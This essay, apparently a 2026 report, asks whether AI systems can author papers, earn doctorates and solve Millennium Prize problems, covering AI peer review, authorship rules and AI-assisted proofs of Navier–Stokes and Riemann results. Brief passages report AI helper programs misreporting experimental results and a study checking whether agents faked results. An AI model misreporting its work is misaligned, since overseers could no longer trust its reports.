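Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, reversed the usual rule and required every paper to have an AI system as first author. AI systems also wrote the first reviews, and human experts judged the leading papers. The conference accepted 48 of more than 250 submissions. People could be co-authors, and had to declare how much of each stage of the work the AI had done. These declarations are the conference's most useful product, because most conferences do not collect them. An acceptance is harder to interpret, since the papers competed only with other AI-led papers and AI systems did much of the judging.

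No fully AI-generated paper is publicly known to have passed a harder review in 2026 than Zochi's did in 2025. Some people have probably published such papers without saying so. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that a detector classed 273 of the 971 position papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 as entirely AI-written, although the rules required substantially human writing. These were submissions, not accepted papers, and the detector's results changed greatly with its settings. A person may also have done the research and used a model only to write it up.

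### When the reviewer is a machine

If AI systems review papers better than people do, conferences might use them to make the test less noisy. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, provide the strongest evidence that AI reviews are better. They used 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well to advise academics before the academics submit to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% had rated the quality of their human review as high or very high.

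Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under the same guidelines as the human experts, and again with a specially written prompt and web access. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the human and AI reviews, and former editors of major journals compared a sample. The AI reviews won on every criterion. They contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The researchers also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge simply preferred AI prose.

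Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviews were less consistent. King and Worthington mention one that covered 119 articles in BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

The Harvard service told its reviewers to help the author, and not to focus on whether a paper met a journal's standard. The finding is therefore about advice rather than the decision to accept a paper. Lu and colleagues tested decisions by comparing their Automated Reviewer's verdicts with ICLR's.

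| Reviewer | Rejects papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 52% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 17% | 52% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. On this measure, the program performs on a par with people, as Lu and colleagues conclude, although they note that the comparison is inexact because the papers came from different conferences. But the program and the human reviewers make opposite mistakes. Given the 100 papers in the earlier example, the Automated Reviewer would accept 21 of the 25 good ones and 39 of the other 75, so it would recommend 60 papers to a conference with room for 25. With a stricter cutoff it would accept fewer papers,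 but it would also reject more of the good ones.

It also used o4-mini, a small model from 2025, and a current model might make much better decisions. King and Worthington's results make that plausible but do not establish it, because a reviewer can give excellent advice on a paper and still misjudge whether it belongs in the top quarter.

Good AI reviews also change what we can infer about an author from an acceptance. Anyone can now ask a model for a review, revise the paper and ask again until the criticisms stop. A human author who does this may well produce a better paper, but if the conference relies on a similar model, she has practised on something close to the real examination. A machine author can do the same hundreds of times, and if it misses the same kinds of error as the AI reviewer, as Nvidia's olympiad system and its AI jury seemed to, neither will catch them. A conference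 that uses AI reviewers should therefore keep some human ones, at least for papers presented as evidence of what AI can do.

### Why a machine cannot be an author

Under the usual rules, an AI could not be named first author even if its paper passed every review. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* reports that major publishers prohibit naming AI tools as co-authors, and that their rules are similar partly because bodies such as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) have set common standards.

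The ICMJE has four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

1. She made a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. She drafted the paper or revised it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved.

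The AI Scientist arguably meets the first two conditions better than many human co-authors do, because it designs the experiments and drafts the text. It could also produce a statement approving the final version, but that approval would mean little because nobody expects the program to refuse.

The fourth condition is the real obstacle. Suppose that two years after publication a reader cannot reproduce the main result, and the editor writes to the author. A human author can look for the original data, admit a mistake and retract the paper. If she made the data up, her university can dismiss her and colleagues will stop trusting her. A language model might answer the editor's email well, but it has no job or reputation to lose, and its developer may have withdrawn it by then. COPE likewise holds that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. It adds that they cannot declare conflicts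 of interest or manage copyright agreements, because they are not legal entities.

If a company offered to answer for its model's papers, the company would be accountable rather than the model, and journals could deal with it as they do with any other employer whose staff publish research.

### Authors who could not explain their papers

The rule assumes that human authors can answer for their work. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), tested that assumption. He picked ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to discuss them. According to TMLR's blog, most of the authors "could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work".

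机器之心 gives the details. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, which left seven papers.

| What the authors could do | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Answer every question | 1 |
| Explain the general idea but not the technical details | 3 |
| Not answer even the basic questions | 3 |

The basic questions included what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant. All three papers in the last row had a single author, so nobody could say that a colleague had handled the part in question. Two authors who failed the basic questions later sent written answers, and a detector classed both sets as entirely AI-written. The author who answered everything acknowledged a serious error in one of the paper's main claims and was allowed to resubmit.

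Shah chose papers that were already likely to be rejected, so his results don't show that three in seven authors overall don't understand what they submit. Still, TMLR now rejects over half of its submissions without full review, compared with about 6% in 2023. Submissions tripled in a year, and single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. Shah himself used a language model to help him read the papers. He objects to authors who cannot take responsibility for their papers, whether or not they used AI.

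The interviews took him 20 to 25 hours, too long to repeat for every submission, so he and his colleagues built an automatic version. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised examination that a program writes for each paper. Some questions ask the author to spot a planted error, and others to defend a design choice that the paper doesn't explain or to say when the method would fail. They tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about their own paper and an unfamiliar one. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

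According to 机器之心, one participant had an AI explain an unfamiliar paper to him from beginning to end before the examination, and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own paper. But even at its best setting, the system was wrong in about 20% of cases, and participants complained about rigid marking. Some could not answer questions about parts that a co-author had done. It would be unfair to reject a paper on this score alone.

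From January 2027, TMLR will use the system to question some submitting authors before full review. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) also says that the journal will expect more ambitious work. The journal will treat research that could be produced with a few generic prompts to an AI agent as a class project, below its threshold. Under a separate rule in TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper written with little or no human involvement is unlikely to qualify, at least with current AI systems.

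The examination tests whether someone understands a paper, and a language model would probably do well if examined on a paper it had just written. The model would then be a better-informed author than several Shah met, but the editor would still have nobody to hold responsible if the paper were wrong.

### The case for naming the machine

The best argument for listing a program as an author is honesty. If a program had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text, readers who see only a person's name will credit that person with abilities she may not have. Universities that hire and promote based on publications will make the same mistake.

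Many cases are less clear. In *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a law professor describes having Claude compare two transcripts of the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr. This took a few hours and about 30 rounds of prompting. Claude kept getting page numbers wrong, and at first only about a third of its side-by-side comparisons were correct, so he checked samples and had Claude fix the errors. He ended up with a 22-page memo, and he asks whether he is its author, its co-author or "just a prompter". Under the ICMJE rules he could be the only author if he approves the memo and agrees to answer for it. That seems right as far as responsibility goes, but readers would not know from his name alone that Claude did most of the comparing.

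Journals already publish papers by people who died before publication and cannot answer for the work, and supporters of machine authorship could also cite this as a precedent. But a living co-author or colleague can usually vouch for such a paper, so the exception still depends on an accountable person, which is all that the rule against machine authors requires.

Journals can meet the demand for honesty without changing who counts as an author. PLOS, for example, requires authors to name each AI tool, explain how they used it and checked its output, and state which parts of the paper it affected. If journals applied this rule consistently, readers could learn what the AI did from the disclosure and find whom to contact in the author list.

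Anyone who uses publication as a milestone for AI should look at the record of the work. "First author" is a poor condition because a machine can meet it at Agents4Science just by submitting a paper, but can't at most journals, however good its research is. A better condition would require that the machine did what a first author normally does, including choosing which papers to submit, and that reviewers at a specified main conference accepted a specified share of them.

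## Earning a doctorate

A doctoral student who publishes a good paper in her first year still has most of the degree to do. The British national standard, quoted in UKCGE's *About Postgraduate Research*, requires both new knowledge that would satisfy peer reviewers and merit publication and a systematic command of a body of knowledge. De Montfort University's *Academic standards* also require the student to show that she can do further research without supervision. The university therefore vouches for her future research, which an editor does not do by accepting her paper.

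A doctoral candidate also has to take an oral examination on her thesis. According to the University of Sheffield's *The oral examination (viva voce)*, the examiners want to confirm that the work is her own, hear her defend it and find out how well she knows the wider field. Times Higher Education's *Do you think this is working?* notes that this examination is a formality in many countries but a real test in the UK, where two examiners, one from outside the university, first assess the thesis independently.

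"PhD-level" question sets test part of what it takes to master a field. Researchers have recently begun to test the rest by giving AI systems the same problems as doctoral students and their supervisors.

### A student and a model with the same manuscript

Fish (2026), in *Stable Menus of Public Goods*, compared a language model with herself as a first-year doctoral student a few years earlier. The comparison used a problem from the mathematics of public choice. A town must decide which of *g* possible facilities to open, and each resident will use the open one she likes best. A choice is stable if every open facility has at least *t* users and, for each closed facility, fewer than *u* residents would prefer it to every open one.

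In one example, a town of nine residents can open a pool, a library, a park or any combination of them, and *t* is 4. Three residents rank them pool, library, park; three rank them library, park, pool; and three rank them park, pool, library. If the town opens only the pool, six residents would rather have the park, and for either of the other facilities there is also an alternative that six residents prefer. If it opens two, one of them gets only three users, and if it opens all three, each gets three, which is fewer than *t*. Opening a single facility is therefore stable when *u* is 7, but no choice is stable when *u* is 6.

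Mathematicians want to know how large the ratio (*u* − 1)/(*t* − 1) must be to guarantee a stable choice whatever the residents prefer. They can raise the lower bound by constructing a town that has no stable choice, or bring down the upper bound by proving that some ratio is always enough.

Two senior researchers paused work on this in 2020, leaving an unpublished five-page manuscript. Fish then joined them, and the three improved both bounds in a 2025 paper. In May 2026 she gave the old manuscript to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and asked it to improve both bounds.

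| Who worked on it | Starting from | Lower bound (higher is better) | Upper bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two senior researchers | – | 2 | *g* − 1 |
| The same two with Fish | 2020 manuscript | About 2.09 | *g* − 2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2020 manuscript | No valid improvement in six trials | *g* − 2 in all three trials |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2025 paper | 2.5 in eight of ten trials, 2.33 in two | *g*/2 + log₂(*g* + 1) in the best of ten trials |

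The 2025 paper was on the web, and the model could browse. Fish relied on the manuscript's different language and notation to guard against leakage, since they made it hard to connect with the paper. None of the model's answers or reasoning summaries mentioned the paper, but she concedes that she cannot rule out a leak. The failed trials are some further evidence against one, because a model that had memorized the paper would probably have produced its lower bound too.

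Fish concludes that the model was "slightly less effective" than the student, but that the student's advantage looks fragile. A few days earlier, the model had started from the 2025 paper and beaten the published lower bound by searching for constructions by computer. When it started from the old manuscript, it considered the same approach but gave up too early. The manuscript wrongly conjectured that a ratio of 2 was always enough, which would have made the search pointless if true. In three of the six trials, Fish told the model to ignore the conjecture, and it still failed.

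Starting from the 2025 paper, the model found one upper bound by a technique that the paper did not use. That bound is an improvement with at least 12 facilities, and with 100 it lowers the required ratio from 98 to about 57. But eight of the ten upper-bound trials produced near-trivial improvements, such as restoring a small term that the paper had rounded away, and the model stopped there. Fish also had Claude Opus 4.7 act as a supervisor and ask the model for better results over ten rounds. In one run this raised the lower bound to about 2.67. In two others the supervisor suggested only small steps, and progress stalled.

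The comparison favours the student in that her result in the table took three people much longer to produce, while the model worked alone for 30 to 90 minutes per trial. But the model had help from Fish, who told it which bound to work on and that progress was feasible. A first-year student is also only beginning to learn research, so a model that nearly matches her on one problem is still some way from the research ability that a doctorate certifies.

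### Six days on an open question

Much doctoral work has no numerical bound to improve on, so the student must decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the structure of the personas that chatbots adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was trained on.

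For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, web access, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper on a six-point scale. They gave the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). These graders had spent months on the same question, whereas conference reviewers may know little about a paper's topic.

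The agents did the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas. Helper programs misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had faked a result to make its paper look better.

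The agents' problems began when their first ideas failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detectors, mostly on artificially altered data, and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

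Doctoral students make such mistakes too, and a supervisor tells them to get better data and start again. AI reviewers gave the agents similar criticism and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own blind reviews. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the scores are low enough that a slightly kinder grader would still have rejected both papers. When the researchers repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, many of the same failures recurred, although this agent did find real-world data. Newer models may do better. The researchers could not test Anthropic's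 strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Sam Altman had set a September 2026 deadline for the intern in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

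By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that the ratio measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It counts an agent's hours whether they lead to a discovery or are spent on a useless experiment.

OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half required people to intervene at least once. The definition of the intern includes even longer tasks, of a few days.

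OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result, so the announcement warrants some caution. The admission about interventions is easier to believe than the headline claim, because it makes the product look worse. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist also used the occasion to call for AI companies to slow down, though a warning about a system's power can also serve as advertising.

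Even by OpenAI's own account, the intern falls short of a doctorate. It works "under human direction", while a De Montfort graduate must be able to work without supervision. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues, who had good reason to be sceptical, found the same gap between strong engineering and weak judgement, so the gap is more likely to be real. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

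### What a thesis should now show

Doctoral students can use these systems too, so universities have to reconsider what a thesis shows about its author. Koberda (2026) argues in *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that a strong mathematics thesis used to be reasonable evidence of technical skill, persistence and judgement. Now readers cannot tell from the document who did the thinking, even if the student did not use a chatbot.

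Koberda wants the degree to certify "intellectual agency" instead. A mathematician with agency decides which problems are worth pursuing, recognises what she does not understand, rejects bad suggestions from people and machines, and knows when to ask an expert. She needs technical skill to do any of this, because she cannot judge an argument in a field she hardly knows. The thesis would still contain an original result, but it would also explain where the problem came from, which approaches failed, what other mathematicians should learn from it and what machines contributed. The student would do some of her work with AI and some without.

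The oral defence would count for more. Examiners might change an assumption and ask what goes wrong, or have the student reconstruct part of a proof. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests many such questions for examinations throughout the degree. In one, a student claims that if a sequence of functions converges at every point and their integrals converge, then the functions converge uniformly, meaning the largest gap between each function and the limit shrinks to zero.

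The claim is false, and *xⁿ* on the interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample. As *n* grows, *xⁿ* tends to 0 at every point below 1 and stays at 1 when *x* = 1. Its integral is 1/(*n* + 1), which tends to 0, the integral of the limit. But however large *n* is, *xⁿ* is close to 1 at points just below 1, so the largest gap between *xⁿ* and its limit never shrinks. A student who had only copied proofs about convergence would probably struggle to find this example at a blackboard. Glickenstein sees the defence as a safeguard that works even if students ignore the rules on AI.

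Koberda warns against relying on it alone, because shyness, disability or working in a foreign language can make a capable student perform badly.

Physicists have reached a similar view from the student's perspective. Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) summarise a discussion among more than 20 researchers who use AI in their work in *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics*. They say that people do a physics doctorate to understand the world for themselves and to become independent researchers. An AI may finish the analysis sooner, but the student doesn't understand it until she has done the work herself, so they think she should sometimes do work that an AI could do for her.

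In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine. The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable using AI to follow and summarise the literature, but much less comfortable using it to write papers, analyse data or design experiments. The respondents chose to take part, so the share among all doctoral students in these fields could be quite different.

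### Whether a machine could meet these standards

Koberda's standard does not exclude machines. He accepts that they may eventually judge, synthesise and choose problems better than people do, but he wants people to keep these abilities so that society still has experts who can question machines' output. Students show independence by working without AI, so examiners applying his standard to a machine would instead have to require it to work without people.

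Current evidence suggests that machines would fail a doctorate through poor judgement rather than lack of knowledge. GPT-5.5 Pro stopped at trivial improvements, and the agents on the NeurIPS questions kept using weak research designs after repeated criticism. Developers can work on both faults, and neither study shows that either fault is permanent.

An oral defence would be a poor way to find out, because a current language model would very probably produce the *xⁿ* example and could answer many questions about a thesis it had no part in. The examination works for students partly because they take it without access to a chatbot.

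The physicists' standard is harder to apply to machines, because it describes what the education is for. If a student comes to understand quantum mechanics, her doctorate has achieved something even if a machine could have done every calculation in it. She would not have gained that understanding by having the machine do them for her. Universities could enrol machines, as the Shanghai Theatre Academy did with its robot, but enrolment is not evidence of understanding. Examiners could question a machine to find out whether it understands the physics, but its answers would be weaker evidence of that than a student's.

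Researchers can find out whether a machine can do further research without supervision even if that question remains open. Machines are easier to test on this than people because a laboratory can give the same model 20 new questions, several times each, whereas a university can't ask a graduate to repeat her doctorate on 20 new questions. Fish's nine trials from the old manuscript show why repetition helps. A single attempt at the upper bound would have made the model look as good as the student, while a single attempt at the lower bound would have made it look useless. Marking takes the most work. Kirgis and colleagues managed only two papers because experts had to spend days on each review.

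## Solving a prize problem in mathematics

An examiner of a thesis has to ask whether its result is new and whether anyone else could have found it easily. A solution to a famous open problem would clearly be new and hard to find, because experts have tried for decades and failed. The best-known list of such problems is in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*. The institute, a private foundation, announced the seven problems in Paris in May 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

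That autumn, AI systems did much of the work on two more, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Both results have machine-checked proofs in Lean, but neither has won the prize.

### The rules of the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, set four conditions:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published the solution.
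2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
4. The solution answers the questions in the problem's official description.

Nobody can submit a solution to the institute directly because, according to its rules, a plausible one would be "effectively unmissable". To judge whether mathematicians have accepted a solution, the institute may look at related articles, conferences and awards. If it thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. It doesn't have to explain its decision, and it normally keeps the deliberations secret for 50 years.

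The institute can relax some of its journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The rules contain no similar exception to the two-year wait, so a proof published in a journal on 1 January 2027 could not win before 2029.

One person can win the prize, or several can share it. The institute pays "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it can include those people in the award. A machine could not win under these rules, for much the same reason that it cannot be the author of a journal paper.

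### A fluid with a push

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a "blowup", in which the speed grows without limit within a finite time. The official description has four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

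| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeats like wallpaper | None | Every flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | Some flow blows up |
| D | Repeats like wallpaper | Smooth force allowed | Some flow blows up |

Statements A and C could both be true, because fluids left alone might always stay smooth even if a suitable push could make one blow up. A proof of C therefore solves the official problem without showing whether A is true.

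Allowing a force does not make C trivial, because the force must be smooth. One could take any flow that blows up and use the equation to work out which force would produce it, but that force usually isn't smooth. A simpler equation, *x*′ = *x*² + *f*, shows why. Suppose we want *x* = 0.5/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. Then *x*′ is 0.5/(1 − *t*)² and *x*² is 0.25/(1 − *t*)², so *f* has to be 0.25/(1 − *t*)², which also becomes infinite at *t* = 1. If we choose *x* = 1/(1 − *t*) instead, *x*′ and *x*² both equal 1/(1 − *t*)² and no force is needed. To prove C, someone must find a flow whose large terms cancel about as well as in the second example, leaving only a smooth force.

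Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that by 2023 they had made a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, blow up under a rough force. They built the flow from infinitely many layers. Terence Tao (2026), a Fields medallist, explains that each layer adds small, fine ripples, which the broader motion underneath amplifies exponentially until they take over. The ripples barely affect the broader motion, which keeps the calculation manageable. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, just as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a curve with corners.

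### Ten thousand agents

Late on 7 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge announced that they had achieved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and two related systems. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, but he did this work in his spare time. He and Buckmaster used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tao called the result "a remarkable achievement" and noted that the arguments contained significant AI input.

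About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved statements C and D for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it:

1. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers set agents to work on all the open ones. They gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others.
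2. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup in the Euler equations with no force at all. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
3. The researchers encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
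4. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours putting it into Lean.

In the agents' solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand. It spins faster and faster, but its core shrinks quickly enough for the total energy to stay finite.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on this problem. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined total of about a century. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

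OpenAI doesn't claim that its researchers supplied any of the mathematics, but they chose the problem, divided up the statements, decided when to move the agents and arranged for groups to share ideas, much as the head of a laboratory would. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls these two mathematicians the heroes of the story, and the institute could include them in any award. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

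Scientific American points out that OpenAI solved the problem as written but not the version many experts have in mind, in which no external force acts on the fluid. It was unclear whether the method could work without that force.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster accused OpenAI of starting work only after it heard about the pair's progress. He also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from their Codex sessions, which included their drafts. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, he said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge left off any joint paper because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would want to "ruin" his own career. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory.

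OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, Smithsonian Magazine reports.

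The accusation concerns contamination more than manners. No solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was available to leak, but a model could have learned from the pair's drafts which approach was working. OpenAI answers that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no force. This is good evidence that the agents did not copy the pair's proof, but weaker evidence that they had no hints, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

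The rumour was a hint, since it suggested that current models could solve such a problem. Fish gave GPT-5.5 Pro a similar hint when she told it that progress on her problem was feasible. The rumour's hint was wrong, because the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues more broadly that mathematicians will have to keep unfinished work secret if companies spend millions to overtake academics whose early results they hear about. This is a serious objection to OpenAI's conduct, but it would not make the proof weaker evidence of what the company's model can do.

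On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper of their own, claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. If it is correct, at least one of statements A and B is false, which answers the question most mathematicians had in mind. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the pair used AI throughout, and that their argument depends on a numerical calculation they had not yet released, so outsiders could not check it. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they published before the paper was polished because they feared that others would reach the result first.

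### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* + …

The sum converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

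These zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, then for any *x* above 2,657 the estimate for primes up to *x* is wrong by less than √*x* · ln *x*/(8π). When *x* is a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,262, out of about 37.6 billion primes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Mathematicians can check the limit for particular numbers by counting primes, but they need a proof to be sure it holds for all of them.

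In August, Anthropic had announced that Claude had increased the share of zeros known to have real part ½. Claude had tried 650 ideas that failed, and staff had offered little more than encouragement. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would not prove it, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total, as the square numbers do among the whole numbers. The November proof uses a different approach from the ones Maynard was discussing.

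Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. In its most basic form, the method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

1. Construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution of the equation.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to be repeated *m* times, as (*x* − 3)² has a repeated zero at 3.
3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *D*/*m* solutions. With degree 60 and five repeats, for example, it has at most 12.

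Mathematicians check the repeats by differentiating the polynomial. Nobody can differentiate whole numbers in this way, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed a substitute for the repeats. Alpöge used a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift replaced one repeat.

Reports differ on what Claude supplied. Freedom Bunker credits it with the chain. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude with the length, √*X*, where *X* is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to limit. Crediting Claude with only the length is probably safer, but the length was important, and Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out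 of their chairs".

The project took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge wrote that he steered the research and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he was not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, and that his description of it, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He might have struggled with some of the questions Shah asked authors at TMLR, although unlike most of them he volunteered the gaps in his knowledge.

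The evidence for how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own account. He works for Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before. He called the timing "horrible" but denied that it had a cynical explanation. The published files can show that the proof is correct, but not who had which idea. Anthropic could provide better evidence by releasing the full record of his sessions with Claude.

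A mathematician working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft with colleagues months earlier, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If he can complete it, mathematicians could have proved the hypothesis without AI, and Claude's advantage was mainly speed.

### What a formal proof settles

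Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files rather than an ordinary paper. This is several times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics that people have written in the language. Nobody could read it all, but nobody has to, because Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. An error anywhere in the code would stop the kernel.

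A reader who trusts the kernel still has to check three things, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains:

- **Extra axioms.** An author can assume something that needed proof. Mathlib relies on three standard axioms, and a simple command lists every axiom behind a theorem.
- **Gaps.** Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. Some shortcuts also rely on software outside the kernel.
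- **The statement.** The kernel confirms that the files prove a certain sentence of Lean. People have to confirm that the sentence means what its author says it means.

The third check catches errors that the kernel cannot. In June 2026, someone advertised a Lean proof that P = NP, which would settle another of the Millennium problems. PostQuantum reports that the proof defined its main statement as "True", which is easy to prove and is unrelated to P or NP.

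People wrote a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib. The statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. A number theorist can compare this with the textbook version in minutes. The formal version mentions 1, where the zeta function is infinite, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

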